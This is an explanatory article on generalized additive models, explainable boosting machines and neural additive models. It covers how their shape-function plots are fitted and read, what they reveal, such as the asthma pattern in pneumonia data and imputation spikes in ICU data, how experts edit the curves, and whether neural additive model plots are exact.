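# Generalized Additive Models and Neural Additive Models: What Their Shape-Function Plots Reveal and What They Hide

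## What is a generalized additive model, and what does a shape-function plot show?

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up functions, called shape functions, one for each input feature. A GAM for the risk of dying from pneumonia might have one function for the patient's age, one for blood pressure, one for temperature and so on. Each function returns a number for the patient's value, and the sum of those numbers, plus a constant, determines the predicted risk. Since a shape function has only one input, it fits on a two-dimensional graph, called a shape-function plot, and the plots for all the features together show the complete model.

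Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced GAMs to statistics in *Generalized Additive Models*, extending linear regression by keeping the sum but letting each straight line become a curve. One of their examples used the records of 306 breast-cancer patients to draw three curves for five-year survival, against age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. Machine-learning researchers later took up GAMs because their most accurate models, such as large collections of decision trees and deep neural networks, were too complicated for anyone to understand, which was a serious drawback in medicine, lending and criminal justice. This work produced two modern kinds of GAM. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its shape functions from many small decision trees, and the neural additive model (NAM) uses a small neural network for each feature.

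### The equation

A GAM with K features has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value for a case with features x₁ to x_K. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability of a yes. The f's are the shape functions, and b is a constant called the intercept. The right-hand side is the score. If every f is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

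The link function g converts the prediction to the score. For a quantity such as the strength of concrete, g usually leaves the prediction unchanged. For a probability p, the usual link is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts a score back to a probability. Hastie and Tibshirani gave two reasons for working on the log-odds scale. First, a sum of unrestricted curves could produce a "probability" below 0 or above 1, and the log-odds link prevents this. Second, the scale turns the prior risk in a population into an additive constant, which suits medical problems where doctors know the general risk and want to find out what modifies it.

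There is also a statistical reason to restrict each function to one feature. One can estimate an outcome without assuming a formula by averaging the outcomes of similar cases, but with many features, hardly any cases are similar in all of them. Hastie and Tibshirani's additive form avoids this problem by smoothing along one feature at a time, where each case has many neighbours. However, a pure GAM cannot represent an interaction, meaning an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another. Many current GAMs therefore add a few pairwise terms, which are functions of two features plotted as heat maps.

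The equation alone does not determine the vertical position of each shape function. Adding 5 to the age function and subtracting 5 from the blood-pressure function, for example, leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) make this point in general form in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), an application to ground movement, illustrates it with two models that have equal total scores but different scores for each term. Software usually deals with this by centring: it shifts each shape function so that its average over the training data is zero, and moves the difference into the intercept. Zero on the vertical axis then represents the feature's average contribution among the training cases.

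That average depends on the people in the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitted a GAM with pairwise terms to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, most of them between 60 and 90 years old. The contribution of age stays negative until about 70, so age lowers a 65-year-old's score, although 65 would count as old in most other populations.

Caruana and colleagues value centring because it makes the model modular. They can delete a term without biasing the predictions, and a model with no terms would predict the observed death rate for everyone. This is only approximately true with a log-odds link, because the average of the probabilities differs from the probability at the average score. Two patients with scores of −4 and 0 have risks of 1.8% and 50%, which average 25.9%, but their average score of −2 gives a risk of 11.9%. It is safer to read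 the intercept as the prediction for a case whose contributions sum to zero than as the average risk in the population.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital model has an intercept of −2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. For an 80-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 180, the age function returns +0.8 and the blood-pressure function returns +0.3. Her other features each contribute zero. Her score is −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.9, which corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.9), or 28.9%.

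The +0.8 for age is the same for every 80-year-old, but its effect in percentage points depends on where the rest of the score stands:

| Score without age | Risk without age | Risk with +0.8 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 2.1 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 23.1% | 11.2 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.0% | 19.0 |
| +2 | 88.1% | 94.3% | 6.2 |

In all four rows, the odds grow by the same factor, e^0.8, or about 2.2. Effects add in log-odds and multiply in odds, but they do not add in probability. For the patient above, no single number of points of risk is due to her age, because the split depends on which effect is added first. Age accounts for 11.2 points and blood pressure for 5.8 if age is added first, but 13.5 and 3.5 if blood pressure is added first.

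This matters when a decision depends on a cut-off. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, who are both told by a logistic model that one more unit of some feature multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk goes from 10% to 35.7%, and Bob's from 25% to 62.5%. If the threshold for "high risk" is 50%, only Bob moves into that category, even though the coefficient is the same for both.

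### How an algorithm fits the curves

The difficulty in fitting a GAM is that nobody observes the individual contributions, only the outcome. Hastie and Tibshirani used a procedure called backfitting, which estimates one function while holding the others still. For an outcome on an ordinary numerical scale it runs as follows:

1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every shape function to zero.
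2. Pick a feature. From each case's outcome, subtract the intercept and the current contributions of all the *other* features. What remains is the partial residual, the part of the outcome that this feature still has to account for.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the partial residuals plotted against the feature. This curve replaces the feature's old shape function.
4. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through all of them until the total squared error stops falling.

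Step 3 works with any method for smoothing a scatterplot. Hastie and Tibshirani fitted short straight lines to neighbouring points and noted that splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, would also work. Splines later became a standard choice. Spline software typically adds a penalty on curvature to the error it minimizes. A heavy penalty forces the function towards a straight line, while a light one lets it follow the data closely. If step 3 fits a single straight line for each feature, backfitting arrives at the ordinary least-squares regression.

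When the model predicts a probability, fitting it takes an extra loop, because the curves are in log-odds, which can't be subtracted from an outcome of 0 or 1. Hastie and Tibshirani's local scoring algorithm computes a stand-in outcome for each case, equal to the current log-odds plus (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), where y is the actual outcome and p is the current predicted probability. It backfits the curves to these stand-ins, weighting each case by p(1 − p), then recomputes the probabilities and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving.

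Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, replaced the smooth curves with decision trees and the backfitting with gradient boosting. The algorithm still loops over the features, but at each turn it subtracts the contributions of all features, including the current one, and fits a very small tree to the remaining error. A tree with two leaves cuts the feature's range in two and assigns a number to each side, such as −0.01 below age 67 and +0.02 above. The algorithm adds this step to the existing age function, whereas backfitting would have replaced that function. Hundreds or thousands of such steps, with cuts in different places, add up to a detailed staircase. To keep the staircase from fitting noise, Lou and colleagues averaged each step over 100 trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the data, a technique known as bagging.

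They compared the methods on five real regression datasets and six classification datasets. With the error of a standard spline GAM set to 1, linear and logistic regression averaged 1.45, the best boosted-tree GAM 0.95, and random forests, which can use interactions freely, 0.84. Most of the boosted-tree GAM's improvement over a linear model therefore came from using curves instead of straight lines, and choosing trees over splines added a smaller gain. On a music dataset, however, the spline GAM had the lower error, 9.27 against 9.42.

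The EBM is a fast implementation of this approach. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented it as part of Microsoft's free software package of the same name. The EBM trains on one feature at a time in rotation, with steps so small that the order of the features should not matter. The rotation also reduces the effect of correlated features, because no single feature can absorb a shared pattern before the model has trained on the others.

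Descriptions of the EBM still repeat this account, but the software has changed. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, since February 2024 the default training begins with a smoothing phase and mixes the rotation with "greedy" steps, which update whichever feature is expected to bring the largest improvement. The page warns that this may change the learned graphs. According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, the default model also includes pairwise terms, and for classification it has three times as many of them as features. Anyone auditing an EBM therefore needs to know its version and settings, and may have many heat maps to examine as well as the curves.

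### Reading a plot

The height of the curve at a given value is the amount the model adds to the score of every case with that value. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, climbs slowly at first, reaches zero at about 70, and then rises quickly to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86.

Differences in height are often more useful than the height itself, because they do not depend on where centring has put the zero. Between a 50-year-old and an 86-year-old who are alike in every other feature, the age curve makes a difference of 0.62 in log-odds, so the model gives the older patient about 1.9 times the odds of dying. A steep stretch means that small differences in the feature matter a lot to the prediction, and a flat stretch means that they do not matter. (If the model has pairwise terms involving age, one has to add the change in those too.)

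Before comparing two plots, it helps to check the vertical axis. Caruana and colleagues drew all the pneumonia curves on one scale for this reason. In a second model, which predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days, age never contributes more than about +0.03, which changes the odds by 3%. Yet the curve looks as dramatic as the one for pneumonia because its axis runs only from −0.06 to +0.06.

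A good plot shows the density of the data below the curve, usually as a histogram. This matters because a GAM returns a number for every value of a feature, even values absent from the training data. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* page gives the example of a toy model trained on the values 7, 8 and 9. The software places its cuts at 7.5 and 8.5, and the last interval runs from 8.5 to infinity, so the model treats 900 the same as 9. Splines behave differently where there is little or no data. In a spam-detection model, Lou and colleagues found that the spline curves rose or fell steeply at high word frequencies, where there were few messages, while the tree-based curves stayed closer to level.

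The bands around a curve come from repeatedly refitting the model to resampled data, and a narrow band means the refits agree at that point. For instance, the age curve for pneumonia dips after 100, which would suggest that centenarians are at lower risk than 90-year-olds. Caruana and colleagues attribute the dip to mild overfitting, because the dataset has very few patients over 95 and the bands there are wide enough to be consistent with a flat line.

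These bands are rougher than classical confidence intervals. Caruana and colleagues, who called theirs "pseudo-errorbars", drew them one standard deviation either side of the curve, measured over 100 refits. They chose this over the narrower standard error because bagging is known to understate the uncertainty of complex models. Refitting the model many times also takes a lot of computation. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive proper confidence intervals for each curve in a computing time that does not grow with the number of data points. Their method trains the model as a moving average of trees instead of a sum, so the intervals do not apply to EBMs trained the standard way. No band based on resampling can correct for something that distorts the whole dataset, such as a feature that nobody recorded.

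### Three claims an auditor may want to check

When people call a GAM transparent, an auditor needs to know which claims its plots support. Auditable transparency is best defined by the claims an outside examiner can check. Three kinds matter here: claims about what the model computes, what pattern the data contain, and what would happen if somebody changed a feature. A plot that supports one kind of claim does not necessarily support the others.

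A shape-function plot reproduces the model's computation exactly. If the plot for age reads 0.8 at 80, the model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of every 80-year-old. An EBM stores each shape function as a lookup table, and the numbers in the table are the numbers on the graph. The toy model from InterpretML has three training rows, each with a country and a number: Peru and 7 with an outcome of 450, Fiji and 8 with 550, and Peru and 9 with 350. Its intercept is 450. Its country plot shows +84.55 for Fiji and −42.28 for Peru, and its number plot shows +42.28 at 7, +15.45 at 8 and −57.72 at 9. For the Fiji row, 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 gives 550, which is what the software predicts. An auditor can repeat this sum by hand for any case.

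The plots of a GAM are the model itself, whereas popular after-the-fact methods such as LIME and SHAP explain a model that nobody can read directly. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. According to Zhang and colleagues, such explanations only approximate the model's behaviour.

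A claim about the data would be "in these records, 80-year-olds died more often than younger patients who were otherwise similar". The toy model shows why an exact plot does not establish such a claim. Fiji and the number 8 appear only once, in the same row, so the high outcome could go with either one. A model that assigns 0 to both countries and 0, +100 and −100 to the numbers 7, 8 and 9 makes the same three predictions, and its curves are also centred. Its plots would be just as exact, but they would show that country is irrelevant. Data fidelity means that a curve matches a real pattern. To check for it, an auditor has to look beyond the plot to fresh data, refits with other algorithms and the relations among the features.

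Even a curve with perfect data fidelity does not by itself support the causal claim that lowering a patient's blood pressure from 180 to 140 would reduce her risk of dying. High blood pressure may accompany some other illness that does the harm, or doctors may treat patients with high readings differently. The model will output a lower risk if someone types in 140, but that only shows how the model behaves. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their own plots causally, and observe that the curves would change if one added or removed correlated features and retrained. They could not tell whether a jump in pneumonia risk just after 65 came from overfitting, from correlation or interaction with other variables, recorded or not, or from a real event such as retirement and the change of insurance that comes with it. Deciding whether treatment would help requires an experiment, or a study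 designed to separate the effect of blood pressure from everything that goes along with it.

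## What have experts found and repaired by reading the plots?

The best-known error in this field is a model's prediction that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Researchers discovered it in the mid-1990s, during a multi-institution project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

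The project still rejected the neural networks. A competing method produced readable if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. This contradicted medical knowledge but matched the records. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

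The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried more about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody could inspect the networks for such patterns, so the project chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by setting the asthma weight to zero or making it positive.

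### The pneumonia model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built the pneumonia model described earlier from one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features covering medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. About 11% of the patients had died. They trained a GAM and a GA2M, which is a GAM with pairwise terms, on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They did the same for a much larger dataset on readmission to hospital. The test AUCs were:

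| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences for pneumonia are small, but they show that a model could be readable without being less accurate on these data. Part of the gain over logistic regression came from the curves. Medical experts had divided age and the other continuous features into ranges by hand for the logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues trained the GA2M on those ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

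The GA2M also lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, a problem the researchers already knew about. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too. These two terms are better evidence of what the plots can reveal, because the 1990s project had not recognized either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they called for further investigation before anyone removed the terms.

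Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found the same three effects in pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. The result did not depend on the type of model, so the patterns are unlikely to be artifacts of the fitting algorithm, but this does not establish that better care caused them. Even for asthma, two papers that Caruana co-wrote differ in how confidently they give that explanation. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact, while Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, write only that researchers "suspect" it.

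The heart rate curve revealed a different problem, in how the hospitals had recorded the data. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, as expected, but the curve was flat between about 40 and 120 beats per minute. The dataset had no recorded rates in this range. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was zero, apparently because staff had not measured it or had considered it normal. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had many zeros for a similar reason.

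Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* that earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the gap in heart rates. Their EBM adds 0.22 to the log-odds of death for a normal heart rate and subtracts 0.04 for a rate of zero. If someone entered a patient's true rate of 80 instead of the customary zero, the predicted odds of death would rise by about 30%. The model can still predict accurately as long as hospitals keep entering zero for normal rates.

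### Right for an insurer, wrong for a hospital

The asthma plot showed only that the model lowers the score of every patient with a history of asthma. People who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients explained the pattern and judged it dangerous. A reader without that knowledge might have concluded that asthma, or the medicine for it, protects people from pneumonia.

Experts also tend to investigate only the curves that surprise them. If intensive care had reduced the death rate of asthmatic patients only to the average, the asthma plot would have been flat and probably nobody would have questioned it. The model would still have underestimated the danger of sending these patients home.

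Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the unedited pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care patients normally receive. Asthmatic patients will presumably keep receiving intensive care, so a lower risk is the correct forecast. A hospital that uses the model to decide admissions, however, changes that care, so the forecast no longer holds.

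Accuracy on test data cannot reveal this problem, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana points out that reproducing such patterns actually raises a model's accuracy score. The AUCs in the table above therefore do not show whether any of the models would be safe to use for admissions.

### A model with thousands of terms

The readmission study by Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823, using 3,956 features. The model had over 4,000 terms, far too many to examine one by one, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each added to an individual patient's score.

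One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. For a second patient with nearly the same risk, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including several for chemotherapy. Together they added about 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. Caruana and colleagues inferred that this patient's cancer was not responding well to treatment, but the model contained only an association between high doses of these drugs and readmission.

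Sorting the terms makes a single prediction easier to check, but it does not replace reviewing the whole model. Reviewers will miss a harmful pattern that affects a rare group of patients unless they examine a prediction for one of those patients.

### Anomalies in intensive care

Several groups have studied MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care records from a single hospital. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with 24,508 cases and 17 features to predict death. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen from the air to the blood. Low values indicate impaired lungs, and risk generally falls as the ratio rises, but the curve also has a sharp, narrow drop at 332.

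In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) found the same drop with a NAM and traced it to missing data. Most patients had no PF measurement, and whoever prepared the dataset had filled the gaps with the average of the recorded values, 332. (Chen and colleagues give the average as 323.6 and the share of missing values as 60%.) Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient's breathing seems fine, so a large group of fairly healthy patients ended up at this value. This explanation counts as confirmed because anyone with the original records can count the missing values and calculate the average.

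The drop hardly affects overall accuracy, because the model's predictions for the large group are about right. But it is dangerous for the few patients whose PF ratio really is close to 332, because their lungs are impaired and the model gives them the low risk of the healthy majority. Chen and colleagues point out that no change to the curve can fix this, because both groups have the same recorded value but need different predictions. The solution is to give missing values their own code, such as −1, and retrain the model.

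Chen and colleagues tried two more sophisticated ways of filling the gaps, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other features or from similar patients, but neither helped. Both gave many presumably healthy patients values well below the healthy level of about 1,000, which lowered the predicted risk of patients with impaired lungs over a much wider range than before. The researchers also wrote a program that searches for sharp spikes at a feature's average. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, where they had missed the spike by eye.

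The curve for systolic blood pressure is harder to explain. Risk rises with high pressure but dips near 175, 200 and 225. Agarwal and colleagues think the dips are "probably" there because doctors start more aggressive treatment at these levels, so patients just above a threshold do better than those just below it. Chang and colleagues call this explanation likely. Neither group checked it against treatment records.

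There is also reason to doubt the dips themselves. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues kept the patients' real features but generated new outcomes from a smooth spline model, so that the true curve had no jumps. The tree-based models still drew an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. At least some of the irregularities can therefore appear without any effect of treatment. (Some other algorithms do not draw the dips even on the real data.)

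Agarwal and colleagues also attribute falls in risk at very high levels of bilirubin and urea to dialysis and other critical care, which is again a guess. They asked doctors about AIDS, which lowers the predicted risk, and the doctors thought this was probably correct because AIDS is more treatable than many other reasons for being in intensive care. That is expert opinion and not a test, but it shows that a surprising curve need not be a mistake. The researchers had no explanation for a dip in the bilirubin curve near 35.

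Lengerich and colleagues compared the curves with treatment records. They used three versions of the MIMIC database that span several decades at the same hospital. In all three, the risk of death rises with blood sodium above the healthy range but falls beyond 150 units, so patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, the use of water and electrolyte replacement also increases at a sodium level of about 150.

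They found a similar pattern for creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. Risk peaks at about 3.5 mg/dL, a threshold in two common scoring systems for intensive care, then declines as use of continuous dialysis rises. This link to dialysis is much better evidence for a treatment effect than a round number alone, but it is still observational. Patients who receive dialysis may differ from the others in ways the records do not show.

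### How to edit a curve

An expert can change one curve of a GAM without retraining the model. The simplest edit is to delete a term by setting it to zero everywhere. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. For the gap in heart rates, Chen and colleagues replaced the curve between 38 and 125 with a flat line at about the level the model had learned for a rate of zero. This edit assumes that risk is the same throughout the range, and the data contain nothing to support or contradict that assumption.

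Caruana advises keeping suspicious features in the model during training and editing them afterwards, when one can see what the model has learned. (Deleting a curve does not always remove the feature's influence, because correlated features may carry the same information.)

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a free tool that lets people without programming skills make such edits. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, connect its ends with a straight line, level it or delete it. Another command forces the selected part to rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all cases and for the affected cases alone, and shows which other features the affected cases have in common. It also lets users undo edits and keeps a history of them with comments.

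A physician on the team used it on a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The temperature curve peaked at 96°F, but a child at 95°F should be in at least as much danger, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, which may have been because doctors delayed treatment while waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the dip, fearing it would make sick children look healthier than they were.

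These edits reflect values as well as medical facts. The physician also raised the model's predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many such readings are probably measurement errors, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate-cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

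The team also edited the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero, which they considered cautious because asthmatic patients may well have above-average risk without special care. They then raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but two survivors among the 28 affected patients in the sample were now classified as high-risk. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

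### Judging whether an edit is an improvement

Caruana is an author of all the medical studies above, but the next example comes from an unrelated group. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* examines an EBM trained on data from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model predicts lateral spreading, in which shaking turns wet soil to liquid and the ground slides sideways. Shallow groundwater should make this more likely because more of the soil is saturated, but the curve lowered the score wherever groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep.

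The researchers found that only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and only 2 of these had spread, compared with 42% of all sites in the dataset. A heat map showed a similar problem for sites with both shallow groundwater and strong shaking, where 2 of 35 had spread. The model learned the pattern from these few sites. The researchers suspect that some unrecorded factor, such as soil type, had protected them, but they lacked the data to check.

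They fitted a steadily falling line to the part of the curve that made physical sense and replaced the rest with it. They rebuilt the suspect regions of the heat maps in a similar way. The edited model was 4–5% less accurate, but the edits may still be right, because the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training data and probably shared its peculiarity. Finding out whether the edited model does better elsewhere would take data from another earthquake.

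In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), researchers edited an EBM that searches satellite images for overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that form above the strongest thunderstorms. The model had raised the score for any visible cloud texture, however faint. The researchers rescaled the curve to give strong texture more weight and shifted it down so that faint texture could count against a detection. They also redrew part of the curve for brightness and removed the error bars there, which was sensible because error bars based on refitting the model don't measure the uncertainty of a hand-drawn line.

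Experts may also disagree about whether a curve needs editing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, four of them from finance, to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work. Two said they had to remove such patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and a strange curve leads to an explanation that makes no sense.

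In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, and fell once it passed 8%. Five of the participants thought the initial rise was reasonable, since people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of these five removed it anyway. One wanted a curve that moved in only one direction and said that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would reflect experience. The other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked finance experts first, and a fourth left the rise in place.

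One of the two who removed the rise also worried that the tool made editing too easy: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot stop someone from deliberately manipulating a model. An edited plot still shows exactly what the model computes, but its shape may not have come from the data. To tell which parts did, an auditor needs the original curves and the edit history.

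## How does a neural additive model work, and are its plots exact?

A neural additive model (NAM) is a GAM in which each shape function is a small neural network with one input and one output. In a hospital model, the age network receives only the patient's age, and the blood-pressure network receives only the blood pressure. Like any other GAM, the model adds the outputs and a constant. The networks are not connected to each other, so the age network's output cannot depend on blood pressure.

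Agarwal and colleagues released the design in 2020 and published it at a conference in 2021. William Potts had proposed a forerunner in 1999, the generalized additive neural network, which also gave each feature its own network. Potts's networks began with one hidden unit (the basic computing element of a network) per feature. A person then looked at plots of the partial residuals, decided where to add or remove units, and retrained the model. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this took so much work that the networks usually stayed at one unit per feature, and they never became accurate.

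### Training all the networks at once

The standard network in a NAM has three hidden layers with 64, 64 and 32 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Such a network has 6,401 adjustable numbers, so a model with 17 features has more than 100,000.

Backfitting and boosting change one shape function at a time. A NAM trains all of its networks together by backpropagation, the usual training method for neural networks:

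1. Take a batch of cases (Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024). Run each feature through its network, add up the outputs and calculate the predicted probability p for each case.
2. Compare p with the actual outcome y. With the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − y. If the model gave a 30% risk to a patient who survived, this error signal is +0.3.
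3. Send the signal back to the networks. Because the score is a plain sum, every network receives the same +0.3. Each one adjusts its weights so that its output for this patient's value goes down a little.
4. Continue with the next batch, and stop when the error on held-out data no longer improves.

Step 3 shows why the data do not always determine how the networks divide up a prediction. The error signal indicates that the total was too high, but not which network made it too high. Training can separate the networks' contributions only by using other patients with different combinations of values.

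### Jagged curves and the ExU unit

Agarwal and colleagues worried that ordinary networks would miss sudden jumps, such as those in the intensive-care data, because training tends to produce smooth curves. They tested this on artificial data with one feature. For each of 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, they drew a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and used it to generate 100 yes-or-no labels. The correct curve therefore jumps at random from one value to the next. A ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units learned a fairly smooth line through the middle, even after 10,000 passes through the data.

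An ordinary unit needs a very large weight to produce a jump, and training changes weights in small steps. The researchers therefore designed the exp-centred unit, or ExU, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

Here b sets where the unit switches on, e^w is the slope, and f is a ReLU capped at a fixed value. Small changes in w have a large effect because it is in the exponent. Raising w from 3 to 4, for example, raises the slope from about 20 to about 55. With w = 4 and a cap of 1, the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.018, which is less than the gap between neighbouring values in the artificial data. A network with 1,024 ExU units followed the jumps much more closely.

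This experiment supports only a limited conclusion, because the probabilities were random and there was no pattern to discover. The researchers say they were testing whether a network can overfit. They also note that the problem does not occur when the network trains on all the data at once instead of in batches. This suggests that ReLU networks can represent jagged curves, but the usual way of training does not easily find them.

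On real data the results were mixed. Agarwal and colleagues chose ReLU units for three datasets (house prices, credit scores and criminal reoffending) and ExU units for two (intensive care and credit-card fraud). On the fraud data, ExU units raised the AUC from about 0.974 to 0.980. On the intensive-care data, both types reached about 0.829, but the ExU curves were jumpier, so we can't tell from accuracy which of the extra jumps were real. A review of additive models by Zhang and colleagues cites later work in which ReLU performed better in practice. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU throughout.

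### What the loss rewards

A network that can fit any jump can also fit noise, so the training objective includes penalties. Agarwal and colleagues minimize

average over cases of [ error + λ₁ · (1/K) · Σ f_k(x_k)² ] + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights)

When the model predicts a probability p, the error is −log p if the outcome was yes and −log(1 − p) if it was no. For a quantity such as a price, the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The last term, weight decay, is a common way to keep the networks' weights from growing too large.

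The middle term, the output penalty, is specific to additive models. It pulls every contribution towards zero unless the data justify a larger one, so an irrelevant feature should get a flat curve. It also affects how correlated features divide a contribution. If two features always move together and have to contribute 1.0 between them, the sum of squares is 1 when one contributes everything, but only 0.5 when each contributes 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the equal split, although the predictions are identical. As a result, the height of a curve can depend on λ₁ as well as on the data.

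Two other techniques randomly switch off parts of the model during training. Ordinary dropout switches off single units, which smooths the ExU curves. Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks, so that the others have to predict without them. This is again meant to spread contributions across correlated features. After tuning, however, the feature dropout rate was zero on four of the five datasets and 5% for the reoffending model.

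A NAM's plots depend heavily on tuning. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) changer or not?*, tried five kinds of GAM with default or recommended settings. On census data, the spline model, the EBM and another neural GAM called GAMI-Net all produced readable curves for the effect of age on income. The NAM overfitted and produced curves too jagged for the researchers to interpret. They could not fix this without extensive tuning.

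### Are the plots exact?

Agarwal and colleagues call the graphs of a NAM "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". The graphs can be exact even though nobody can read a neural network's thousands of weights, because the weights affect predictions only through the network's output. When a network has only one input, we can calculate its output for every possible value. For age in whole years from 18 to 100, this takes 83 calculations, and the resulting table could replace the network without changing any prediction. Tabulating an ordinary network with 17 inputs is impractical, because even ten values per feature would give 10¹⁷ combinations.

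Plotting a continuous feature exactly takes a little more work. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is always made of straight pieces. The three-layer network described above can have at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 pieces, and a single layer of 1,024 capped ExU units can have at most 2,049. A program could find every corner and draw a plot that is exact everywhere.

The usual, simpler plotting method is to evaluate the network at a series of points and join them up. The plot is exact at those points but may miss something between them. If a feature runs from −1 to 1 and the plot uses 100 points, they are about 0.02 apart. Two ExU units with w = 5 can together produce a spike only 0.013 wide, which could fall between two points and never appear. An EBM avoids this problem because its table already lists every step. An auditor of a NAM can guard against hidden spikes by using a finer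 grid, including every value that occurs in the data, and checking that the plotted contributions for individual cases add up to the model's actual score.

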